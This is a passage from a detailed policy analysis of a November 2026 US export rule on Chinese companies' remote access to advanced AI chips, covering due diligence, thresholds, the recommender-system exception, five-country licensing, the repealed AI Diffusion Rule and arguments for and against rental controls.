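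Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so the foreign direct product rule matters more for the ordinary rental than the missing minimum does. The AI Diffusion Rule extended that rule to chips going anywhere in the world. BIS has since rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept this extension. Without the extension, the Taiwanese manufacturer could have argued that American law didn't cover its shipment to Osaka.

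### What suppliers and operators have to find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They have to check whether people or companies in Macau or the D:5 countries hold any stake in a customer or control over it, directly or through others. Foreign chip factories have the same duty, mainly because of other changes in the rule that concern chip designers.

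Before November, the Taiwanese manufacturer's main task was to find out who owned the Osaka operator. Now it also has to ask who the operator's customers are, who owns them, and how much computing power they will get. If one of the customers is a reseller, the manufacturer may have to ask about the reseller's customers too. The operator has better access to most of this information because it signs the contracts, but it has a commercial reason to keep its customers' names private.

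BIS also expects suppliers to look for kinds of ownership that don't by themselves make a company covered. For example, a start-up might have its headquarters in Singapore, no parent company and a Chinese investor that holds 30 per cent of its shares. It doesn't appear to be covered, because it has neither a headquarters nor an ultimate parent in China, but BIS would still expect a supplier to look for the investor's stake. The supplier would then want to know whether the investor in fact controls the start-up, and whether some of the computing power is really for the investor.

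In its general guidance, BIS already tells exporters to resolve "red flags" before a sale. A plausible red flag would be an order for 5,000 chips from a new operator that has no known customers in its own country and gets its money from a Chinese cloud company. The supplier couldn't rely on a signed statement that no Chinese company will use the chips if everything else it knows suggests otherwise. It could ask for the main rental contracts, or make the operator promise to seek permission before taking on a large Chinese customer. It is hard to predict how much of this BIS will accept as enough, but it will probably depend on the size of the order.

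### The exception for recommendation systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use. A recommender system uses a record of what someone has watched or bought to predict which other videos or products they are likely to choose, and puts the most likely ones at the top of the page. It may need thousands of chips because it does this for hundreds of millions of people. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security as advanced general-purpose models.

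The exception could matter a great deal to Chinese companies that sell goods or run social media services abroad. A Hangzhou company could keep using several thousand chips in Singapore to choose which products to show its customers in Indonesia, and the operator would not need a licence under section 744.24 for that work. As 박 points out, the exception has conditions, so having the word "recommendation" in a customer's contract won't be enough to qualify.

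The exemption is hard to apply because recommender systems run on the same chips as language models. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 3,000 H100s from the Osaka operator for recommendations and another 500 to train a chatbot. If the exempt chips don't count towards the threshold, which seems the natural reading, the operator is providing only 7.9 million TPP for other purposes and doesn't need a licence. If the retailer then moves 500 chips from recommendations to the chatbot, the non-exempt total rises to 15.8 million TPP and the change in use requires a licence, but the operator wouldn't notice the change unless it monitored what the retailer was running.

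Recommender systems and language models are also becoming harder to tell apart. Some newer recommender systems use the transformer, the same basic design as language models, and a retailer's shopping assistant might both recommend products and answer questions about them. A narrow reading of the exception would cover only the ranking of products, videos and advertisements, but a broader reading could cover most of what a large online shop does with AI.

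### Data centres that already have Chinese customers

Many data centres were already renting large numbers of chips to Chinese companies when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". A pending application would apparently not be enough, so operators depend on BIS to decide in time.

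The rule gives the 90 days to data centres that were already providing the computing power before publication, although Johnson describes the period as one for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Morrison Foerster describes a separate 30-day clause, with conditions, for shipments that were already on their way. That period would end on 19 December if counted from 19 November. An operator that signs up its first large Chinese customer after publication gets neither period.

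The deadline is awkward for the five- to seven-year contracts common in South-East Asia. An operator that signed one in 2025 may have relied on it to borrow the money to build the data centre. If BIS refuses a licence, the operator can cut the Chinese customer's share to below 12 million TPP or end the contract. Either way, it then has to find another customer to rent the chips. The operator could also ask whether the Chinese customer's work fits the exception for recommender systems, although Morrison Foerster treats how the exception and the deadline interact as a separate question.

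The penalty for missing the deadline is vague. "Future export restrictions" could mean that BIS would refuse licences for the operator's next orders or add the operator to the Entity List, which BIS names elsewhere in the rule as a possible response to evasion. Either would hurt a company that needs new chips every few years to stay competitive. Both would matter less to a company that had all the chips it needed and planned to run them until they wore out, though even that company would need spare parts.

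BIS doesn't explicitly say in the rule that existing rentals are lawful until February. The deadline for continuing them implies that operators may carry on until then, but BIS also makes claims in the rule about the legality of past rentals, and some operators dispute those claims or may do so later.

### Chips inside the United States

Chinese companies can also rent chips in American data centres, but the rule is unclear about whether it covers such rentals. In one place, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to data centres "wherever located", but elsewhere in the same text it refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centres. In announcing the rule, the bureau refers to data centres in third countries.

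A company needs a licence under section 744.24 only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and all three involve a foreign country. If an American cloud company buys 10,000 chips from an American supplier and installs them in Virginia, none of these has taken place. The company can rent all the chips to a developer in Beijing without a licence under this section. The phrase "wherever located" therefore most likely means anywhere in the world to which someone can export, reexport or transfer a chip.

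Chips in American data centres might still count towards the threshold if they are linked to chips abroad. Suppose a cloud company rents a Chinese customer 600 H100s in Virginia and wants to export another 300 to Canada, where they will work with the first 600 as one system. The 300 chips are well below the threshold on their own, but the customer would have access to 900 across the two sites. If BIS counts all 900, the company needs a licence to ship the 300 to Canada, although it could have installed them in Virginia without one.

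## Licences for five countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Since 19 November 2026, the November rule's other main control has required companies to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company headquartered in the US. Unlike the control on remote access, this requirement applies regardless of what the supplier knows.

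This is probably the bigger change for the Malaysian-owned operator outside Kuala Lumpur. Its supplier now has to apply for a licence even if all the operator's customers are Malaysian. BIS can refuse the licence or approve it with conditions, such as forbidding the operator to rent anything to covered companies. That would be stricter than section 744.24, which allows 12 million TPP.

Morrison Foerster describes the requirement as covering chips going "to or within" the five countries, so the operator would also need a licence to sell its servers to another Malaysian company. BIS has also abolished the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders, so a supplier may need a licence to send even a single server to a university in Bangkok.

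### Why these five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with someone other than the stated buyer. Later in the same document, it calls the risk "unacceptable". Its summary of the rule gives no evidence for any particular country.

On 23 November, a week after the rule's release, BIS added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). Three of the seven have "Megaspeed" in their names. The listings are some evidence for including those three countries in the rule. The case for including Indonesia is less clear, since INF Tech rented Blackwell chips there rather than diverting them. BIS does not explain in its announcement or summary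 why it chose Brazil, the only one of the five countries outside South-East Asia.

If operators respond by building in other countries, such as the Philippines or India, the Commerce Secretary can extend the licence requirement to those countries. An investor planning a data centre just outside the five countries has to allow for that.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and that it may restrict imports from them, require new licences for advanced chips, or lower their status in the US export control system. The EAR sorts countries into groups, and a country's group affects what its companies can buy without a licence. A lower status could therefore hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI, such as buyers of machine tools or aircraft parts. BIS may also put foreign companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List, or temporarily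 ban exports to them.

These threats apply to any country, not only the five. It is unclear what counts as "tolerating" evasion. BIS might act against a government that never checks where imported servers go, or only against one that ignores a specific American complaint. Singapore said on 17 November that it was studying the rule, as AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports.

### The exclusion for American companies

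An American cloud company can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence required for the five countries. The exclusion covers any company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is, so the cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary qualifies. Neither a Malaysian company with an American minority investor nor a Japanese or German cloud company would qualify.

The condition is a monthly report. Stan writes that the American companies have to file it, but Morrison Foerster assigns the duty to whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. If Morrison Foerster is right, an American cloud company that buys servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer depends on the manufacturer to file the report. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors, Gayed (2026) writes that the duty is in section 743.10 of the EAR. The article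 gives 1 December 2026 as both the start of the first reporting cycle and the first deadline, but the two dates can't both be right if each report covers a full month.

It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a Malaysian operator buys chips to rent them all to an American AI developer. Morrison Foerster writes that the exclusion covers American "ultimate consignees or end users", and the developer uses the chips in the ordinary sense. But BIS has not traditionally treated a cloud customer as the hardware's end user. A careful supplier would apply for a licence or ask BIS first.

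BIS does not justify the exclusion in its summary. One plausible reason is that the US government can more easily inspect and punish an American company than a Malaysian one. The exclusion also gives American companies a commercial advantage over foreign competitors, as Gayed notes. A Singaporean cloud company has to wait for a licence before it can expand in Singapore, while an American competitor there does not.

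### Chips made to order

Chinese companies can also try to get AI chips by designing their own and using an intermediary abroad to have them made by a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is meant to help foundries and chip packagers, which enclose and connect the finished chips, comply with the controls. These firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless its designer has approved or authorised status or they can overcome the presumption in another way. For example, a suitable packager could confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November rule removes some of these options for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips, which now include the five. According to Morrison Foerster,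 the location of the designer's ultimate parent can also matter. A small design firm in Singapore may therefore need approved status, or its foundry a licence, even for a chip unrelated to AI.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. In the rule's official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warns that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance. It also expects large economic and social benefits if trustworthy users abroad can use the technology securely. BIS tried to sort buyers worldwide on the basis of these risks and benefits.

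The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement for some. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, that could receive chips without a licence. China and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred from receiving them. Gayed counts more than 120 countries between these two groups, including all five on the November list as well as India, Poland and Switzerland.

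BIS would have presumed in favour of granting licences for the middle group until a country reached its quota. The standard quota was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, needed no licence and didn't count towards the quota.

A company that wanted more could apply to become a "validated end user", which meant meeting detailed security requirements in return for a general authorisation. There were two kinds:

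- A national validated end user could build data centres in specified places up to a specified size. It received its own allocation of computing power, which did not count against the country's quota, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains. Any company could apply unless it was a covered company.
- A universal validated end user could build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries with a single authorisation. Only companies with headquarters in the United States or the 18 allied countries could apply.

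A cloud provider with universal status had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. A provider with a million equally powerful chips could therefore have had up to 250,000 in the middle group, with at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia.

The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. That threshold was about 30 times the computation estimated above for Kimi K2. Companies from the United States and allied countries were exempt unless they were sending weights to an embargoed country.

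This part could have affected Chinese developers who rent chips, because it covered some weights produced abroad on American-designed hardware. A developer in Beijing that trained a very large model in Malaysia might have needed a licence to copy its weights back to China. But few if any Chinese models were that large in early 2025, and Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models.

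### Why BIS dropped it

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but a few days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster connects the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Polish companies, for example, would have faced a quota that German companies would not, even though Poland is a NATO member.

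Gayed adds that the quotas drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. That would be a natural response, but BIS abandoned the rule after only four months, which left little time to change suppliers.

The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the EAR, unenforced, for another 18 months. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times, reports that the delay in replacing the rule allowed billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips to reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Enforcing the rule would probably have reduced this trade without ending it, since BIS would have applied a presumption of approval to sales to Malaysian-owned operators until Malaysia reached its quota.

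### What BIS removed and what it kept

The November rule deletes the worldwide licence requirement, the quotas, both kinds of validated end user for data centres and the control on model weights. It also deletes the exemption for the 18 allies, which they no longer need without a worldwide requirement. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS has gone back to the older licence requirements for three country groups in the EAR (D:1, D:4 and D:5) and extended them to the five countries. Group D:4 includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so buyers there still need licences.

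BIS kept both the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and an exemption for manufacturing. According to Kelley Drye, the exemption lets private companies outside China and the other D:5 countries receive chips without a licence if they are only developing, producing or storing them and are not themselves covered companies. Factories that assemble servers in Malaysia and Thailand should therefore still be able to receive chips without a licence, but would need one to sell a finished server to a nearby data centre.

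### Three buyers under the two rules

In August Tom's Hardware called the draft on remote access a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". For the published rule, this is a fair description of the map. Five countries have been added to the older list, where the AI Diffusion Rule would have covered the world. It is a poor description of what happens inside those five countries, as three buyers show:

| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule, if enforced | In practice before 19 November 2026 | November rule |
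|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator buying 1,000 H100s for local customers | No licence, as a small order | No licence | Licence |
| Malaysian operator buying 5,000 H100s for local customers | Licence likely, within Malaysia's quota | No licence | Licence, with no national quota |
| American cloud company building in Malaysia | One authorisation, with up to 7 per cent of its chips in Malaysia | No licence | No five-country licence, but monthly reports |
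| Indian company buying 5,000 H100s for local customers | Licence likely, within India's quota | No licence | No licence |

The small Malaysian operator is worse off under the November rule than under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS dropped as too burdensome. Its 1,000 H100s total 15.8 million TPP, well within the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders. The larger order would have needed a licence under either rule, unless the operator had become a validated end user. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would have reviewed that order with a presumption of approval, and it would have used about a tenth of Malaysia's quota. The November rule has no quota that could run out, but it also gives the operator no fixed amount that BIS has more or less promised to allow.

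The American cloud company does much better. It can put any share of its chips in Malaysia, provided someone files the reports, though the control on remote access still applies. A Japanese cloud company is at a disadvantage. It could have applied for the same universal authorisation as its American competitor under the AI Diffusion Rule, but under the November rule its suppliers need a licence to send chips to Malaysia, just as they would for a Malaysian buyer.

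Compared with what companies had to do on 18 November, the new rule adds licence requirements for buyers in five countries and reporting requirements for American companies. Indian buyers with only local customers can carry on as before. Gayed calls the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. The repeal removes a great deal of text from the regulations, but BIS had never enforced that text.

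## The case for controlling remote access

Most of the case for controlling remote access depends on renting a chip being much the same as buying one. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomes the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026): "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." Selling those chips to Chinese companies already required a licence, so his statement describes the new rule only if renting is much the same as buying.

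Mike Lawler, the Republican representative who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls, as Tan reports. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, published early in 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, similarly calls rental a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

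### From rented chips to weapons

The security argument goes like this:

1. Chinese developers can't get enough computing power at home to build the models they want.
2. A rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one.
3. A ban on shipping chips, without a control on renting them, therefore mostly changes where the chips sit.
4. The resulting models can help China's armed forces and intelligence services.

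There is good evidence that Chinese developers are short of computing power. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal in Japan comes to about $80,000 a chip, and a company with plenty of equally good chips at home would have little reason to pay that, though Tencent may also want servers near its foreign customers. IST thinks sales of Nvidia's H200 to China help Chinese companies make up a shortage of computing power for training frontier models, the most capable models of their time. How much the shortage holds them back is a matter of judgement. Good engineers can get more out of the chips they have, as DeepSeek did with its H800s despite the slower connections between them, so a shortage may delay a model by a few months or by much longer.

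The claim about rented chips is close to a technical fact. A chip does the same arithmetic whoever owns it, and training suits renting because it doesn't require instant responses. A renter does give up some secrecy. A Chinese military laboratory might not want to put classified data on a server in Malaysia, where the operator's staff could in principle inspect it. But a developer could train a general model there on ordinary data, copy it to China and adapt it to classified data on far fewer chips.

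If both claims are right, it makes little sense to control shipments but not rentals. Tan describes this inconsistency as the core rationale for controls on cloud computing, and the Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Chinese companies have used this route. Tan also reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, though this doesn't show that they obtained it.

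The word "mostly" in the third step is a judgement. Even without a rental control, the shipping ban made Chinese developers depend on foreign operators, who in turn depended on Washington for their next chips. If a developer that loses its rented chips can get equivalent computing power from Chinese manufacturers, smugglers or a data centre in Virginia, the new rule will also mostly change where the chips sit. Its supporters have to assume that these alternatives are scarce or inferior. Tan partly supports this assumption, reporting a severe near-term shortage of Chinese AI chips available for export.

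Finally, the Bureau of Industry and Security worries that advanced models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage, disinformation, attacks on computer networks and the theft of algorithms. Tan adds that the Pentagon uses the same kinds of chips in automated targeting projects, which shows that the hardware has military uses.

The claim that models trained on rented chips will end up doing military or intelligence work for China is a judgement. INF Tech, for instance, used its chips in Indonesia for finance and science. The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it treats a Chinese games studio much like a defence contractor. Supporters can defend this by pointing to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. Outsiders also have little chance of learning which companies have been asked to help.

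Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so the Chinese military could often use one without asking the company that made it. But it could use a published American or French model just as easily. Denying computing power to Chinese developers therefore weakens the military only to the extent that it stops them from making models that are better, or better suited to the military's needs, than those anyone can download.

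The argument is precautionary, so it doesn't depend on proof that a particular rented chip has contributed to a particular weapon. Supporters say that if advanced models might give a rival army a large advantage, the United States shouldn't supply the computing power for them while it waits to find out. They accept a definite commercial loss to reduce an uncertain military risk, and people who accept all four steps of the argument can still disagree about whether the risk is large enough to justify that loss.

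### Commercial lead and bargaining power

Moolenaar also says the rule will help protect "America's lead in the AI race", which is a broader aim than keeping models away from the Chinese army. Tan makes the commercial argument. American developers have invested billions of dollars in their models, and if Chinese companies can use American chips to match those models sooner, and perhaps more cheaply, they could take a large share of the world market.

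This version of the argument is easier to support with evidence than the military one, because Alibaba and ByteDance compete with American AI companies and have trained models on rented Nvidia chips. But it has less to do with the danger that BIS describes, since a Chinese chatbot can win customers in Brazil from American competitors without threatening national security.

Tan also explains how a rental control could help American diplomats. As long as Chinese companies can rent the best chips abroad, Beijing has less reason to make concessions in return for licences to import weaker ones. Export controls have helped in negotiations before. The Trump administration secured continued access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending some newly expanded controls.

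This view is hard to reconcile with the security argument. A control is useful in a negotiation only if the government might lift it, and the government shouldn't lift this one if rented chips are as dangerous as BIS says. Under Moolenaar's "not for sale" position, an American negotiator couldn't offer to lift it.

### Is the rule strict enough?

Moolenaar calls the rule "an important step" and doesn't mention its threshold, its exception for recommender systems or its review policy. Many members of Congress want stricter export controls overall. According to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*, hostility to Nvidia is growing in both parties, and Republicans have joined Democrats in promising action on chip exports. Their complaint is about export controls as a whole, and public criticism from supporters of tighter controls has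 focused on data centres in the United States and chip sales to China. But anyone who accepts the security argument also has grounds to object to the details of the rule.

The threshold is about 760 H100s, enough to train a model on the scale of Kimi K2 in nearly four months. A developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators and run a different experiment on each set, without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24. IST describes controls on remote access as a move towards managing how much computing power a company accumulates and uses over time, but the threshold doesn't do that because it is the same however long the contract lasts.

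One defence of the present threshold is that a lower one would cover many customers who pose no danger. If it were a tenth as high, ten ordinary H100 servers would be enough to require a licence. Tan, writing before the rule, suggested that BIS look only at clusters large enough to train frontier-scale models, and thought INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips were orders of magnitude too few. By that standard, the present threshold, at about a seventh of INF Tech's computing power, is already strict.

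Tan seems to underestimate what small clusters can do. On the same assumptions as before, INF Tech's chips could complete the main training run for a model like Kimi K2 in under three weeks. Tan may have been thinking of the largest American models, which need far more computing power. So the threshold looks reasonable if the aim is to keep Chinese developers from catching up with the best American models, but too high if the aim is to stop them from training more models as good as their 2025 ones.

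A strict supporter of controls might also object to the exception for recommender systems. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains language models. On this view, the exception lets such a company keep a large reserve of advanced chips abroad and try to move some of them to other work undetected. But BIS considers recommender systems less dangerous, and such a move could itself require a licence.

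BIS also lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI, but it exempts the systems that decide which posts people see on social media. It may have had fabricated text and video in mind, but a member of Congress who worries about Chinese influence through TikTok is unlikely to find recommender systems harmless. The exception is probably easier to defend on commercial and diplomatic grounds. Tan recommends sparing ordinary commercial uses such as streaming and storage because controlling them would lose operators a great deal of revenue and annoy the operators' host countries. The same reasoning applies to recommender systems, although they are a harder case than streaming because they need the advanced chips.

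Case-by-case review is hard to reconcile with BIS's description of the rule as a "logical extension" of the controls on purchases. If a rented chip is as useful as an owned one, rentals should face the same presumption of denial as purchases. A defender could reply that rentals vary more than purchases do. BIS may want to refuse a developer of language models and approve a Chinese-owned carmaker that simulates crashes. It can also cancel a rental more easily than it can recover a chip. And BIS learns from each application who is renting what, which it had no routine way to learn before.

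That defence assumes that officials will use their discretion for security reasons. Some Democrats have doubts about how the president deals with Beijing. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about the meeting. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes the news conference as part of a Democratic effort to pressure Trump. He later suggested that Lutnick might have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel with China, which won't have reassured them. A presumption of denial would make it harder, though not impossible, to trade licences for concessions.

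### Data centres in the United States

Tan objects that a control like the November rule covers only rentals in third countries, which gives Chinese companies an obvious reason to rent in the United States instead. Tan favours controlling rentals in both places at once, as the Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to do.

In June 2026 Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, also introduced the Cloud Security Act, which deals with American cloud providers. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer's complaint that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy". The bill is mild. It would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily, with legal clarity they now lack, but a provider that reported nothing could still rent chips to a developer in Beijing.

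BIS can fairly answer that it has little power over sales within the United States. Defenders of the rule can add that the gap is less attractive than it looks if the risk of American surveillance keeps Chinese companies away, as it may. But by the supporters' own argument the gap would still be a risk, because a developer that did rent servers in Virginia could copy the finished model to China.

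### Selling chips to China while restricting rentals

Critics can also reasonably call the rule inconsistent, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* had eased the policy on H200 sales to China in January 2026. They can ask why a Chinese company should need permission to rent 1,000 H200s in Japan when the US government may let it buy 1,000 and keep them in Shanghai.

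One reply is that the two policies differ less than they seem to. BIS now reviews both transactions case by case. The rule also mainly affects Blackwell chips, which the January policy doesn't cover. Read literally, Moolenaar's phrase "our most advanced AI chips" is consistent with selling the H200.

The comparison gets worse for the administration because rentals are easier to control than exports. An operator in Japan can cut off a customer in an afternoon. Once an H200 is in China, as IST points out, American officials have difficulty auditing how anyone uses it or enforcing the licence conditions. If BIS had to allow one of the two, the security argument would favour the rental.

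IST therefore criticizes the sales, which it says help Chinese developers build better frontier models by giving China high-end chips it wouldn't otherwise have. The administration hoped that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American designs, but IST sees no sign that they are slowing China's effort to replace those designs. A supporter who agrees with IST would do better to accept that the two policies are inconsistent and call for an end to the sales than to pretend that the policies are compatible.

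Among supporters, only Tan offers an argument for combining remote access controls with chip sales. If Chinese companies can't rent Blackwell chips, a licence to buy a chip slightly better than China's own best becomes more valuable, and Washington can ask for more in return. This could work, but only if Beijing wants the chips. Tan says Beijing's response to the H200 offer has been lukewarm and that it has been pressing Chinese companies to use domestic chips instead.

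## The case for leaving remote access open

People who favour leaving rentals lawful or only lightly regulated also base their case on the difference between renting a chip and selling it. They argue that if Chinese developers are going to use American chips somewhere, the US government should prefer those chips to be in a data centre in Osaka, where an operator can see who is using them, rather than in Shanghai.

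### Watching customers and cutting them off

Cloud companies already measure each customer's use in order to bill for it. For this reason, IST says rented access "can appear more traceable than physical exports". It adds that a provider can in principle reduce or end a customer's access in real time. If the Osaka operator rents 2,000 H100s to a developer in Beijing, it knows who pays the bill, how many chips are running and for how long. A supplier that ships 2,000 H200s to Shanghai knows none of this after delivery unless the buyer tells it.

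Blocking remote access might also make matters worse by pushing companies toward smuggled chips, whose use nobody measures. IST thinks companies that lose access to rented chips could try to buy hardware instead, which would increase demand for smuggled and grey-market chips.

Tan adds that remote access might benefit American intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so its agencies might learn from rentals what Chinese developers are building and how good it is. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, partly to protect privacy, but they are technically able to. Tan leaves open how valuable this intelligence is, and thinks Congress should find out before it cuts off remote access.

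The intelligence argument is strongest when the cloud company is American. Chinese companies may have chosen operators like the Malaysian-owned one outside Kuala Lumpur partly because they are not American. The argument therefore supports encouraging Chinese developers to rent from Amazon or Microsoft. Section 744.24 does not do that, because it treats American and foreign operators alike.

Before November, an operator could cut off a customer, but BIS had no routine way to make it do so, and the operator would have lost revenue. Intervention could also come too late. On the assumptions used earlier for Kimi K2, Tencent's 15,000 Blackwell chips, if linked in one cluster, could complete that model's main training run in about two and a half days. An official who learned of the run from a monthly report could be weeks late, and the developer would keep its copy of the model. Rentals may still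 be safer than sales, but only if someone has the power to intervene and finds out in time. That is a better argument for licensing rentals than for leaving them unrestricted.

Tan also describes a case for waiting. A control on rentals could quickly reduce China's AI capacity if Chinese AI became more threatening, but the administration "can pull this lever only once". Two administrations could have limited rentals through conditions on export licences but did not. Tan thinks they probably judged that remote access was not yet an imminent threat.

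The longer officials wait to restrict remote access, the less leverage they will have as Chinese chips improve, and Tan says that American leverage is already waning. Officials also don't have to impose the full restrictions at once, since case-by-case review lets them become stricter over time.

### Customers who turn to Chinese chips

Nvidia is the most prominent advocate of a different argument. According to Tan, the company contends that broad access to American computing power makes foreign developers dependent on American technology. Much of this dependence comes from software. Developers usually program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's own programming tools, and a team that has spent years writing and tuning CUDA code has to redo some of that work to move to Huawei's chips. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips keeps writing for CUDA, and its rent helps the operator buy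 more Nvidia chips.

If BIS refuses to let a Chinese developer rent servers with American chips, the developer has a reason to switch to Chinese ones. The $1.2 billion that Tencent agreed to spend in Japan could go to a Chinese chip maker instead. Tencent's engineers would find faults in the chips and their software, which would make both easier for the next customer to use. After a few years, Chinese developers might have much less need for the American chips that Washington can withhold.

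Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) attributes similar thinking to officials such as David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and crypto, who wanted more of the world to use American technology. It says that a complete cut-off could speed up development of foreign substitutes, while limits on quantity and performance could keep competitors "in a long-term follower position". This reasoning supports supplying second-best chips, as the administration's H200 policy does, much more than it supports renting out Blackwells, which are better than anything Chinese companies can lawfully buy.

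IST argues that each new layer of monitoring, like refusing access, can shorten the time in which American companies have influence over Chinese AI. Controls may therefore "compress the period of interdependence" that makes them effective.

Supporters of controls reply that remote access has not made Chinese companies loyal to American technology. As Tan summarises their view, it gives Chinese competitors "the runway to close the innovation gap". The Chinese government is pushing companies towards domestic chips regardless of US policy, so Tencent's engineers may have to learn to use them anyway. Extra orders would also help Chinese chip makers less if they mainly lack factory capacity rather than customers.

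The dependence argument is also hard to reconcile with the control argument. Chinese developers will build their work around American chips only if they expect to keep using them, but rentals appeal to Washington partly because the US government could end them. IST notes that hardware a company owns is less exposed to sudden policy changes than computing power it rents. A developer that hears American officials praise rentals for being revocable has good reason to start testing Chinese chips.

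### Costs for other customers

Operators have to check their customers to find out which ones have ties to China, though many may have none. Tan expects this work to fall largely on cloud providers, raising their costs and reducing their revenue. Foreign-owned data centres might then buy Chinese chips because they come with fewer conditions. Large sums are at stake. Tan reports that the biggest American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Countries that turn away from American chips might also do so from American technical standards and data rules.

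Lawyers also expect the Remote Access Security Act to create a lot of paperwork. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) tells companies to prepare for closer customer checks and "transaction-level documentation". The bill would affect cloud providers, data centre operators and technology platforms as well as hardware makers. The November rule applies to fewer transactions than the bill could, but it also makes companies investigate their customers' customers.

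Trade associations made similar complaints about earlier rules. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, went through specific provisions of the AI Diffusion Rule to show "its complexity and highlight some of its impracticality" (SIA, 2025).

BSA, a software trade association, wrote to BIS in August 2026 about the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on listed companies to the firms they own. BSA wanted BIS to manage security risks "without unnecessarily undermining US technology leadership or competitiveness". BIS had suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, and BSA was still asking whether it would take effect. BSA had earlier recommended compliance tools and safe harbours, which protect companies from penalties if they follow defined steps.

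Both complaints apply to remote access, though neither association was writing about it. An operator that signed a seven-year contract at the start of 2025 has since seen BIS drop two worldwide licensing plans and then issue the November rule without prior notice, as Johnson reports. BIS later posted an FAQ on the rule, along with instructions for the reports that American companies' suppliers must file, and warned that the instructions "may change".

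The checks themselves are probably affordable. A customer has to rent hundreds of chips before section 744.24 applies, and on a contract of that size a few weeks of lawyers' time is a small expense. The uncertainty is more serious. A bank lending for a data centre can allow for legal fees, but it can't easily estimate the chance that BIS will refuse the operator's largest customer in the third year.

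### The American AI Exports Program

Critics can also argue that the rule works against the government's own plan to sell more AI abroad. The American AI Exports Program grew out of a July 2025 executive order. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American-led companies to propose complete packages of servers, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications for foreign buyers. The groups could apply for 90 days from 1 April.

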